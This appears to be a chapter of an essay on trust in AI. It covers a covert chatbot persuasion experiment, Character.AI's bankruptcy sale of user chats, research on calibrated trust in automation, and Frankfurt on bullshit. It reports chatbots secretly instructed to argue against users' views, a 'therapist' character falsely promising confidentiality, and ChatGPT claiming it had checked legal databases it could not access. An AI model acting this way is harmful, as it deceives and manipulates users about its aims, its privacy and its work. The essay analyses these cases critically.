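Misplaced trust is most dangerous when someone can exploit it. A company could build a chatbot that people like and then have it secretly steer their opinions. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot service and tried this on 3,160 registered voters. During the first four weeks, the researchers did not try to change the voters' views on the policy being studied, and average trust in the service rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

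For the next eight weeks, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Other participants used an ordinary version, and some of them then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In terms of support for a payment of $1,500 a month, these were shifts of about 1 percentage point for covert persuasion, too small to distinguish from no effect, and 21 points for the open conversation.

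The main reason seems to be that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added economic news and topic suggestions to the service for everyone, but 40% of the covert group still never saw a mention. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, it would be only about 0.06 standard deviations among them. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments, which put people straight into a persuasive conversation, probably overstate the danger to democracy.

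When AI persuades people, the reason may be the amount of information it provides rather than its warmth. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, set AI systems against champion debaters and professional canvassers in nearly 19,000 conversations, and the AI won reliably. They traced its advantage to the amount of information it could produce quickly. When they limited it to human typing speeds and message lengths, human experts who had practiced against it could match it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that there is no evidence of such power outside studies, although political campaigns and intelligence agencies could use it. This is somewhat reassuring, but an effective covert campaign would be hard to detect.

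These findings suggest that a well-liked chatbot has limited influence on opinions its users never asked about. It may take weeks, for example, before a chatbot has an opening to discuss basic income. The findings are less reassuring about hospitals, because a patient who writes to her care team about a frightening word has already raised the subject and is waiting for the answer.

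## Whether simulated care exploits people who know it comes from a machine

Unlike the patient in version C of the hospital case, who doesn't know that a machine wrote her letter, someone who uses a companion app usually knows that the messages come from a machine, and may pay a monthly fee for the app. If the company hasn't misled anyone about what the product is, it is less obvious what the company could be doing wrong. Baier's expressibility test helps here because it concerns what each side counts on in the other, and a company can fail it without lying.

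### What the user and the company rely on

Suppose a widower talks every evening to a companion chatbot that says "I care about you," and he knows it is software. Nobody knows whether the chatbot has any state of mind he could rely on, so for the test, the other party to the relationship is the company that runs it.

A subscriber relies on the company to keep the service going because it wants his subscription. Telling the managers this would not make them want his money any less. He may also rely on them to keep his secrets. Telling them that might strengthen whatever concern they have for his privacy, but it might also remind them how much his secrets are worth.

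The company could be relying on several things in him:

| What the company relies on | What would probably happen if it told him |
|---|---|
| The conversations help him | He would keep using the app |
| He enjoys the character, as he might enjoy one in a novel | He would keep enjoying it |
| He believes the chatbot is fond of him | He would start to doubt it |
| He doesn't know what the company may do with his secrets | He would know, and might confide less |
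| He opens the app out of habit | He might resent it, and open the app anyway |
| He has nobody else to talk to | He might resent it, and still have nobody else |

Baier's test condemns reliance on qualities that would weaken if the person knew about the reliance. A company passes if it relies on a user finding its chatbot useful or enjoyable. It fails if it relies on his belief in the chatbot's affection or his ignorance about his data. Habit and loneliness are harder to classify because knowledge may not weaken them. A lonely man doesn't become less lonely when he learns that a company is counting on it, and many people keep smoking even though they know that cigarette makers count on nicotine.

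The widower can only cancel his subscription, whereas the frightened wife in Baier's example at least had a household to control. So a relationship that looks exploitative may pass the test, as Baier feared could happen when people don't take offense. Her later advice, to trust people who welcome a more equal relationship, works better here. One could ask whether the company would be pleased if the widower made friends and needed the app less, which it would not be if it measured its success by the hours he spent talking.

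### Carter's verdict on AI companies

In *Is trust between AI institutions and the public "morally rotten?"* (2020), Sarah Carter, then a doctoral student in Galway, applied the test to the companies that develop AI. She began by listing what the public entrusts to them: expert advice on policy, the job of producing innovations that benefit society, and public resources such as education. She borrowed the list from the bioethicist David Resnik, who had drawn it up for science.

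Carter couldn't observe what executives were counting on, so she inferred it from what a company did after a scandal. Her example was Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which users learned that political advertisers had used their data to target people in the 2016 American election. Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, argued that Facebook made few changes and waited for the anger to pass. Carter reasoned that if this is true, the company relies on the public forgetting. People who realized this would trust it less, so the relationship fails the test.

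This part of the argument holds if Zuboff is right about Facebook. Counting on people to forget resembles Baier's case of the wife who counts on charming her husband into forgiving her. Baier gave up the test because people seldom know their own motives, and Carter also partly avoids that objection by looking at conduct. But she generalized from one company's response to one scandal, and relied on a critic's interpretation of that response. Google and Apple, which she also named, may be counting on something else.

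Carter also argued that people and their governments rely on legal liability, which amounts to the limited trust found in contracts, and she counted this as a second failure. It seems to be a different kind of failure. Baier thought contracts covered too little of what people count on, but she didn't call them rotten. Companies already know that the public relies on the courts. They may look for ways to escape liability, but neither side has to keep its reliance secret.

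### Secrets for sale at Character.AI

A company in bankruptcy must tell a court what it owns and what it wants to sell, which makes it easier to see what the company has been relying on. Character.AI let people create chatbot characters and publish them for others to talk to. Smalley (2026) reported in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the service had 12 million active monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it. The figures came from a filing by the US Trustee's office, which oversees bankruptcies for the Justice Department. The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and set out to dispose of "all or substantially all of its assets", according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

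Those assets included the chats. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that children had told the site's "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm and eating disorders. One character that posed as a therapist told two consumer groups testing it, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" (quoted by Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*). The US Trustee's office found that the chatbot gave similar assurances to users who asked about privacy. But the company's written policy, which the office called "ambiguous", allowed it to transfer personal information if the business changed hands. The company revised that policy on July 1, while it was looking for a buyer.

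On November 14, Character.AI chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been registered in Delaware the day before. The company asked to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made it disclose that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

*Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) described the contract that the two companies signed that month. The buyer would pay $10 million for the app, the brand, the AI models and the chats. The deal required a court order that let the chats move without further consent and protected the buyer from claims over past conversations. Character.AI's promises to the buyer about users' consent and age checks lapsed when the sale closed. The buyer did not commit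 to any privacy or safety rules afterward.

The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale of Character.AI's assets. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reported more than 21 million American accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The coalition argued that state law forbids the company to sell chats that users wrote as minors or that contain sensitive information. The buyer would not have to honor users' requests to delete their chats, according to Duncan (2026) in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats*, a statement from Oregon's justice department. The states wanted the judge to reject the terms of the sale, or at least to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive data.

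Smirks and Pangs won the auction, though at a higher price. Character.AI valued the winning bid at over $32 million in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of that is cash. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, partly for a license to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. Character.AI denied that it was selling user data to "a data buyer". It said that the chats were moving with the platform so that people could keep their characters and histories, that the buyer was committed to high standards of privacy, and that no under-18 accounts or associated data would move. The court has not yet approved the sale, and hearings are scheduled for December 7 and 8, 2026.

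Excluding minors meets one of the states' main demands, if the company can tell who is a minor. It does nothing for adults, and it may not undo past uses of children's chats. Character.AI has disclosed that it trains its models on users' interactions, and Jones pointed out that a model can retain personal information after the company deletes the conversations. He cited two cases in which the Federal Trade Commission ordered companies to destroy both improperly obtained data and the models they had built with it.

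In Baier's terms, users had left something valuable in the company's care, and the company then put it up for sale. It also seems to have relied on users not expecting this. A teenager who knew that an investment firm might one day own the conversation would probably have told the "therapist" less. The test depends on what would happen if users knew about such transfers. The company could argue that it concealed nothing because its policy mentioned them, but a sentence in a policy doesn't mean that users knew, especially when the chatbot gave the opposite answer to anyone who asked. Perhaps nobody at the company chose that answer, since a language model playing a therapist will tend to produce the promises that therapists make. Even so, the company benefited from the frankness the promise encouraged, and it could have corrected the answer.

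Some users may want the transfer. A person who has talked to the same character for two years might be more upset to lose it than to learn that its owner has changed. Sydney Saubestre, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Smalley that a seller should at least have to get users to opt in before passing on their data. Such a rule would come close to applying Baier's test, because the company would have to tell people what data it held and what it planned to do, and would then find out how many agreed.

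### Fiction, journals and real benefits

A defender of companion chatbots can condemn this sale and still deny that simulated care exploits people. People cry at films without believing that the characters exist. They write in journals that can't care about them, and feel better afterward. The widower may be doing something similar when he reads "I care about you". If it helps him through the evening, a critic who calls him exploited may be underestimating him.

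Interviews with users give this defense some support. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) studied 24 adults who used AI systems such as ChatGPT for emotional support at least once a week. Over two weeks the participants wrote 92 diary entries about their conversations and supplied 75 transcripts, and each then gave an interview. All 24 valued the convenience, and one wrote, "It's there whenever I'm in trouble." They did not mistake the AI for a human friend. Their trust grew partly from familiarity, as the system's answers became more personal, and partly from their understanding of the technology and their awareness that they controlled the conversation.

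The same study also gives a reason for doubt, because the systems' uniformly personal, positive and persuasive language seemed to discourage users from remembering that they were talking to a machine trained to converse. Apparently, people can know this and still not keep it in mind during a conversation about a divorce. Most participants also said they had fewer privacy concerns with AI than with people. That is reasonable if they feared gossip, but Character.AI's users would have had another risk to consider.

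The sample probably makes the technology look better than it is. Volpato and colleagues recruited frequent users, which left out people who had tried AI support, disliked it and stopped. They also excluded people taking mental health medication, and most participants were young city dwellers in Britain. The findings therefore show that some people can use simulated care while understanding what it is, but they are weak evidence of how many do.

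Other defenders of AI empathy begin with the faults of human empathy. The psychologist Paul Bloom has argued that it is limited and biased, and people do tend to feel more for their families than for strangers. *In praise of empathic AI* (2024), by Michael Inzlicht, Bloom and two colleagues, explores the possibility that an AI system could offer sympathy to anyone and never get tired. For many people the alternative to AI is no help at all. Volpato and colleagues cite estimates that at least 70% of people with mental illness worldwide receive no treatment.

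This is a good reason not to ban such systems, but a benefit doesn't rule out exploitation. A landlord who owns the only vacant room in town can charge a desperate tenant double and still leave her better off than she would be on the street. The comparisons with fiction and journals also fail because of the company's role. A character in a novel can't learn the reader's secrets, and the manufacturer of a paper journal doesn't receive a copy of what the user writes. If a companion app worked like a journal, its maker could tell users everything it relied on without losing anything.

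### What people still feel when they know

Experimenters can test part of this defense by giving people the same text labeled as written by either a person or an AI. If readers feel understood only when they think a person wrote it, the benefit depends on a false belief. If they still feel understood when they know an AI wrote it, at least that part of the benefit remains after disclosure.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional experience of their own and received a reply, which the researchers attributed to either a human or an AI. People found the reply less empathic when they thought it came from an AI. The difference was mainly in two components of empathy, sharing the person's feelings and being motivated to help. Many participants also preferred waiting for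 a human's reply to getting an AI's immediately.

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two more recent experiments, which found a weaker effect. It used 100 short pieces of advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending, half written by people and half by GPT-4. In the first experiment, 641 participants each rated five texts on five-point scales, after being told that a human wrote them, that an AI wrote them, or nothing about the author. The AI's advice scored higher for overall quality (4.02 against 3.58), and the label made no significant difference to any rating.

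For the second experiment, with 500 participants, the researchers repeated the label on every page and added a small picture of a person or a robot. This time the label had some effect:

| What participants rated | AI wrote it / human wrote it | Labeled AI / labeled human |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 4.05 / 3.46 | 3.60 / 3.91 |
| The author detects the person's feelings | 4.17 / 3.50 | No significant difference |
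| The author seems to share those feelings or experiences | No significant difference | 3.08 / 3.41 |
| The author wants to engage with empathy | 4.28 / 3.93 | No significant difference |

The last row is closest to what Baier meant by goodwill. Readers rated the AI's advice higher on this measure than the human advice. An AI label did not clearly reduce their rating, but its effect narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for significance, so it may well be real and small.

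The most likely reason the two sets of studies differ is that Rubin's participants had described their own troubles, while Festor's judged advice meant for someone else. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that people in acute need of empathy might react differently. Festor's team also chose the texts that earlier readers had found most human, and measured each kind of empathy with a single question, which makes small effects harder to detect.

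The experiments suggest that people's feeling of being understood holds up fairly well when they learn a machine wrote the text, but their sense that someone shares their feelings does not. Whether they still feel cared for seems to depend on whose troubles are being discussed. The experiments cover only part of Baier's test, because the researchers told participants who wrote the text but not what a company hoped to gain from it.

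### Being wrong about what it is, what it can do and whom it serves

The philosopher Judith Simon distinguishes four kinds of deception in *Generative AI, Quadruple Deception & Trust* (2025):

- People can be wrong about whether they are dealing with a human or a machine.
- They can be wrong about what AI is capable of.
- Someone can use AI to create deceptive content.
- Deception can also result when companies build AI into other software.

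Simon argues that all four make it harder to judge who is trustworthy, and so lead to misplaced distrust as well as misplaced trust.

An "AI" label corrects a user's mistake about what they are talking to. It can also help when AI is built into other software, such as a hospital message system that starts drafting replies, if the label appears on each message. But it does little to correct mistaken ideas about what AI can do. A user who knows that the "therapist" is a program may still think it can keep a secret, even though the company stores every word. A label also doesn't make false content true. Someone who reads "This character is AI" above "That's a promise" may believe the promise and conclude that the machine is especially discreet.

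The mistake that matters most for the widower is being wrong about whom the system serves, which Simon doesn't list separately. He could understand exactly how the chatbot works and still not know whether its owner had tuned it to comfort him or to keep him talking. To learn that, he would need to know about the owner's business.

### Disclosure law and plainer machines

The law concentrates on people mistaking a chatbot for a human, which labels can correct. California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to give clear notice that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might otherwise take it for a human. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI and, by default, repeat the notice at least every three hours with a suggestion to take a break. Operators also need a procedure for dealing with users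 who express suicidal thoughts, and people harmed by a violation can sue.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has a similar rule for AI systems that interact directly with people. Providers must design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Act set August 2, 2026, as the start date for this duty.

California's repeated reminders make sense because people easily forget a label. In Festor's first experiment, which took about nine minutes, 288 of 931 people could not correctly recall what the instructions had said about the author. In the second, which showed the label on every page, 103 of 616 could not, although dropping the group that got no label may also have made the task easier. But neither notice rule helps the widower much, because he already knows that he is talking to software. The exception for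 obvious cases may mean that he gets no notice at all, and neither rule requires a company to tell him that it is counting on his loneliness.

Another approach is to change how the system talks, for example by stopping a chatbot from claiming feelings, using pet names or saying that it has missed the user. Schneier pointed out that companies choose to make AI seem human and could choose otherwise, and Carroll similarly proposed building merely reliable AI. Judging by the experiments of Kadambi, Anthis and their colleagues, such changes would probably reduce users' trust only slightly.

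Festor and colleagues recommend almost the opposite. They think designers may benefit from language that signals understanding and concern. The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because a chatbot can show that it has understood what the widower wrote, and suggest that he call his sister, without telling him that it loves him. Signs of understanding can be accurate and can still work when readers know they come from an AI. Readers who know this discount a claim of love, which has no good evidence behind it.

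A plainer manner also has limits. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery works in a machine-like voice too, and a company could sell the records of a plain chatbot just as easily. The second problem requires the chatbot's answers to match what its owner may do. If a user asks whether a conversation is private, the chatbot could reply that the company keeps a copy and may pass it to a buyer. Some users would then, with good reason, confide less.

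## What research on trust in automation adds

When a chatbot user learns that the company keeps a copy of every conversation and starts confiding less, he brings his trust closer to what the service deserves. Engineers and psychologists studied this kind of adjustment long before chatbots existed, because pilots and plant operators who trusted a machine too much or too little could cause accidents. Under Premise 4, we should expect some people to trust what doesn't deserve it, and methods from this research can be used to measure that.

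### Pilots and plant operators

In the early 1980s, computers began to advise people on complicated decisions. According to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024), early studies found that users followed this advice too readily, even when it was clearly wrong or irrelevant. By the late 1980s, researchers were also worried about the safety of nuclear power plants.

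*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) brought together two decades of such work. It began with accidents in which people relied on automation too much. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and didn't take over even as it crashed the plane. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake, refusing to use automatic controllers and losing much of the benefit. Following a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley, Lee and See called too much reliance "misuse" and too little reliance "disuse."

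"Trust in Automation: Designing for Appropriate Reliance" (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the individual is uncertain and vulnerable. This is looser than Baier's sense because the agent needs no goodwill and can be an autopilot. The paper also separates trust, an attitude, from reliance, which is behavior. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it, because she has no time to switch it on or because she trusts herself more to run the plant by hand.

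Trust and reliance affect each other. Operators who distrust a machine don't use it, so they may never notice if it improves. Those who trust it check it less, miss some of its faults and may then trust it even more. In one study, people whose only task was to monitor a system caught almost all its failures. In other studies, people who also had additional tasks missed more failures, and experienced pilots did no better. A nurse who reviews AI drafts between other jobs, as in version B of the hospital case, is in much the same position as those pilots.

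### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See identified three grounds on which people trust automation. They can be applied to the tool that drafts a hospital's letters:

- Performance is what the system does and how well it has done it, such as how often the tool explains test results correctly.
- Process is how the system works and whether its method suits the situation. A patient might ask whether the tool reads her medical record or only her message.
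- Purpose is why the designers built the system and whether people are using it as intended. The hospital may have bought the tool to answer patients sooner, or to employ fewer nurses.

Purpose corresponds to what psychologists who study trust between people call benevolence, so it is the ground for trust closest to Baier's goodwill. People can trust a machine on this ground before they see it work. In one study, operators who had read about a system's purpose trusted it strongly from the start. Lee and See reported that trust is fragile when it has only one ground and more stable when it has several.

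Lee and See also found that people judge systems by features with no obvious connection to performance. In a survey of more than 1,400 people, websites gained credibility by listing a street address and showing photographs of the organization. Lee and See warned that a computer that spoke like a conversational partner might give people false expectations. They advised designers to aim for "appropriate trust, not greater trust", which is close to O'Neill's view that trust should be well placed.

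### A worked example of calibration

Calibration is the match between how far people trust a system and how reliable it is. Overtrust leads to misuse, and distrust leads to disuse. Lee and See added two finer measures. Resolution is how much a person's trust varies with the system's ability. Someone with poor resolution trusts an excellent system only slightly more than a bad one. Specificity is how closely trust follows the ability of a particular part of the system, or the system's ability at a particular time.

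Suppose a benefits office uses an AI assistant to answer questions from the public. Of every 100 questions, 80 are routine, and the assistant gets 90% of them right. The other 20 are unusual, and it gets 60% of them right. A clerk would get 85% of the unusual ones right.

If the office accepts every answer from the assistant:
(80 × 0.10) + (20 × 0.40) = 8 + 8 = 16 errors

If it sends the unusual questions to the clerk:
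(80 × 0.10) + (20 × 0.15) = 8 + 3 = 11 errors

A manager who knew that the assistant was right 84% of the time would be perfectly calibrated on average, but she would still get 16 errors in 100 questions if she accepted every answer. She could also choose the wrong remedy by relying on the average. If the clerk gets 85% of the routine questions right too, he looks slightly better than the assistant, but giving him all 100 questions would still produce 15 errors, and he would have to answer five times as many questions as if he took only the unusual ones. She needs specificity, meaning 90% confidence in the assistant's routine answers and 60% in its unusual ones.

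If every answer begins with "I understand how stressful this is" and continues in the same assured voice, the tone can't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a widow asks about a pension her husband earned in two countries and doesn't realize that her question is unusual. If she knows only the average accuracy, she will be 84% confident in an answer that deserves only 60% confidence.

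The assistant could be just as kind and still help her by admitting, even imperfectly, when it is unsure. Suppose it says "I'm not certain about this" on 15 of the 20 unusual questions and, needlessly, on 8 of the routine ones. If the office sends those 23 questions to the clerk, and within each type the assistant is equally accurate with or without a warning, there will be about 13 errors. This achieves most of the possible improvement. In the warmth study described earlier, the warmer models made more mistakes, so anyone who took their tone as a sign of accuracy would have been misled.

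### Experiments on confidence and explanations

Several recent experiments test whether such warnings help. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, saw advice from a simulated AI that described itself as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could then change their answer. The scripted advice was right on 10 of the puzzles.

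When the AI was confident about correct advice or unsure about wrong advice, participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points. When it was confident about wrong advice or unsure about correct advice, accuracy rose by only 2 points, which may have been chance. Participants were more likely to give up a correct answer when the wrong advice sounded confident, and they tended to reject correct advice that sounded unsure.

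People found confident advice more useful, rating highly confident advice 2.48 on a four-point scale and slightly confident advice 1.87. Whether the confidence was accurate mattered much less, with ratings of 2.21 when it was and 2.09 when it wasn't. A developer who trained a system on such ratings might therefore make it sound more certain without making it better calibrated.

Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the 18-point gap. The researchers also knew which advice was right, while a real language model has to estimate this. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) wrote that current models could not reliably express uncertainty and that users tend to mistake polished style for reliability.

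Models can express doubt in ordinary words as well as with labels. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, by Kim, describes a 2024 experiment with 404 people. Some participants saw AI answers to medical questions that began "I'm not sure, but", while others saw answers that began "There is uncertainty, but". Expressing uncertainty made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, and the first-person wording had the stronger effect. A human manner can mislead people, but it can also help them if it conveys real doubt.

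Explanations are less dependable. In a paper also called *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer eight factual questions, each with the help of an AI answer prepared in advance. Half of the AI answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with clickable sources, some with both and some with neither. The table shows the percentage of questions participants answered correctly.

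| What came with the AI's answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations led people to follow the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, while sources improved their answers in both cases. Which of the two is more useful depends on how often the AI is right. If people behaved the same way with the benefits office's assistant, 72% of their final answers to routine questions would be correct with explanations and 69% with sources. On unusual questions, 54% would be correct with explanations and 57% with sources. The sources in the experiment were mostly accurate and relevant, so the result may not hold for a system that invents sources.

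Some explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. When the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 30.3% of the time if they saw a contradictory explanation, 26.8% if they saw no explanation, and 16.7% if they saw a consistent one. Removing contradictions without correcting the answer would therefore make an AI more misleading.

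How people first hear about a system also affects how they perceive it and rely on it. Kim described two 2025 experiments, with 470 and 604 people, in which some participants watched a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. People who saw the companion video attributed more thought and emotion to the models. The machine video made people rely less on inconsistent answers. A hospital that introduces its AI as a caring companion might affect how critically patients read its letters.

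Few researchers have measured what people do after they discover an error. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies, only one of which deliberately introduced AI errors and tracked how people responded. In that study, people's stated trust fell modestly and their reliance on the AI fell even less. One experiment can't establish a general pattern, but it is a reason for caution about polls. A patient may tell a pollster that she distrusts the hospital's AI and still follow its advice when no nurse is available.

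### Judging a chatbot without a confidence label

Most chatbot answers come without a measured level of confidence, so users have to judge them in other ways. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) considered five methods people use to decide whether to believe something they read online, and argued that chatbots frustrate all of them to some degree.

People often judge a claim partly by who is making it. Magnus thought a chatbot could not be an authority, because it models what people write and has no separate model of the world. One of his examples is a lawyer, fined in 2023, who had asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had cited were real. ChatGPT replied that it had checked legal databases, but it had no access to them and the cases did not exist.

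People also consider style. Someone who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics, because people usually pick up the language and the knowledge together. A chatbot can have the language without the knowledge, just as it can write the kind words a nurse would say without feeling her concern.

Judging a chatbot's answer by its plausibility mainly helps readers reject absurd answers. A plausible answer may still be only a guess that the chatbot has stated as fact.

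People can also test a source on what they already know. Magnus calls this calibration, though Lee and See use the word differently. This works with human experts because their knowledge is unlikely to end exactly where the tester's does. But a chatbot that explains a well-known theory correctly may invent details about an obscure one. Someone who tests the benefits assistant on ten familiar questions will probably see about nine correct answers, and may then trust it too much on the unusual question they need answered.

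Finally, people compare several sources. Magnus thinks asking several chatbots adds little, and someone who will consult traditional sources anyway may not need the chatbot.

Part of this argument is out of date. Many chatbots can now search the web and link to the documents they cite, so a lawyer can open the court's own page and check that a case exists. He then relies on the court's authority and needs the chatbot only to find the page. The experiment with clickable sources suggests that this helps. The points about style and testing are still more relevant, because a fluent answer and a few correct ones are weak evidence that the chatbot will answer a harder question correctly.

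### Competence and alignment

Magnus's five methods are all ways to decide whether a claim is true, but a user may also want to know whose interests the system serves. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind and Google Research distinguished trust in an assistant's competence from trust in its alignment with the user's interests and values. Users also need both kinds of trust in the developer.

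Their example is close to Schneier's hotel recommendation. A user thinks of her assistant as a friend, but its developer designed it to favor airlines and hotels that paid for access. Every flight it lists may exist at the price it gives, so checking its accuracy would not expose the problem. She is right to trust its competence but mistaken to trust its alignment. An assistant's role can encourage the same mistake. People may expect one that gives medical advice to be committed to their health, as a doctor has a professional duty to be.

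Manzini and colleagues asked for evidence at three levels. At the level of the assistant's design, developers should test how people respond to it as well as whether it answers correctly, and change features that create false impressions. The assistant can still be friendly, since a warm AI tutor can help a child learn calculus without misleading her about what the tutor is.

They also wanted evidence about the developer's practices. Developers should publish claims about safety and privacy that are precise enough for others to disprove, have independent teams test their systems, and monitor for problems after release. But a company has commercial reasons to judge itself favorably, so the last level is third-party governance, in which regulators and outside auditors check its work and users can seek redress.

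This division of labor is convincing, and more so because employees of a large developer argued that developers can't vouch for themselves. But such evidence can only reduce the need for trust.

Ordinary users will have to trust the regulators and specialists who read most of the documents. A hospital patient didn't choose the assistant or its developer, so she also needs evidence about the hospital that chose them, including whether it checks the letters sent in its name.

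### Misplaced trust as more than an error

Research on automation gives premise 4 a precise meaning. In one sense, simulated care damages trust if it makes people's trust match reliability less closely, which experimenters can measure even when total trust rises. But researchers in this tradition mostly treat misplaced trust as an error that better displays or training can correct. That makes sense in a paper mill, where the owner, the designer and the operator all want the controller to work, but a companion app's owner may profit from misplaced trust. Manzini and colleagues complained that some studies of trust in AI simply look for ways to increase it, and that companies could use the results to win trust they don't deserve.

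Research on trust in automation also leaves out betrayal. In experiments on a simulated plant, operators' trust fell after a fault, then gradually recovered once the machine worked again. If the patient in version C learns that no nurse wrote her letter, the hospital could make its AI more accurate, and she might come to rely on it more. But the false signature was not a fault in the machine, and she would still have reason to resent it.

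Most of these studies also follow one operator at a time. Lee and See acknowledged that researchers had not yet studied groups that share responsibility for automation. They said such groups would need "meta trust", which is trust that another person's trust in the machine is appropriate. The patient in version B depends on meta trust. She never sees the draft and can't tell how carefully the nurse read it, so how well her trust is calibrated depends on how well the nurse's is.

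The research is even less useful for understanding trust as a shared good. In the plant experiments, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. This finding may not apply to institutions, because patients deceived by one hospital may wonder what other hospitals are willing to do, while a broken pump is no evidence of the motives behind other pumps. If the finding did apply, a deceptive hospital would harm only its own reputation, and Bok's comparison of trust with air would fail.

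Lee and See can answer part of this criticism, because their concept of purpose already covers the designer's intentions. They wrote that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers, and they connected purpose with loyalty and shared values. An operator who asks why a company built a system is therefore asking much of what Baier would want to know.

The reply works when designers and users want the same thing. Lee and See expected that people who learned a system's purpose would tend to trust it to achieve the goals it was built for, and they advised designers to explain that purpose in terms of the user's goals. But if a company built the widower's companion chatbot to keep lonely people subscribed, he is using it as intended, and learning its purpose would give him reason to trust it less. Evidence from someone outside the company would protect him best,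 since the company has a motive to make its purpose sound kinder.

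## Bullshit, sincerity and machine output

A company that calls its chatbot caring may know that the description is false, or it may never have asked whether it is true, because the word "caring" sells subscriptions. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought these were different faults, and that the second did more harm to truth. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, many writers applied his account to language models. They argued mostly about facts, such as whether an article a chatbot cites exists, but their debate also bears on premise 3, that AI produces signs of care without sincerity or care.

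### Liars and bullshitters

In *On Bullshit* (1988, first published in 1986), Frankfurt warned that people often use the word "bullshit" as a general term of abuse, and that any exact definition would be "somewhat arbitrary". He still thought he could say how bullshit differs from lying.

A liar needs a view about the facts, but a bullshitter doesn't. A doctor who lies about a biopsy believes that it shows cancer and says that it doesn't. As Prospect explains, liars have to think there are facts that someone could know, since those are what they misrepresent. As an example of bullshit, Fisher (2024) describes a visiting politician who says that the people make this town the wonderful place it is. He doesn't know or care whether this is true, and he doesn't mind whether his audience believes it, as long as they think he is speaking sincerely. His statement might be true, or the town may owe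 everything to its natural resources. According to a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a bullshitter always tries to deceive people about "his enterprise", meaning what he is up to when he speaks.

Frankfurt concluded that bullshit is "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are". Liars pay attention to the truth to avoid it, while bullshitters ignore it. The publisher's summary of *On Bullshit* adds that too much bullshitting can eventually weaken a person's capacity to tell the truth, which lying does not do. This compares habits rather than individual statements, since a single lie about a biopsy can kill someone and a politician's empty compliment probably hurts nobody. The claim about habits is plausible, but Frankfurt reached it by analyzing a concept, not by studying people who bullshit a lot.

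One of Frankfurt's examples is very mild. Fania Pascal, a friend of Ludwig Wittgenstein, had just had her tonsils out and told him she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein replied in disgust that she didn't know what such a dog feels like. On Frankfurt's reading, her carelessness about accuracy annoyed Wittgenstein. Most people would have understood that she wanted sympathy.

### Sincerity as a substitute for truth

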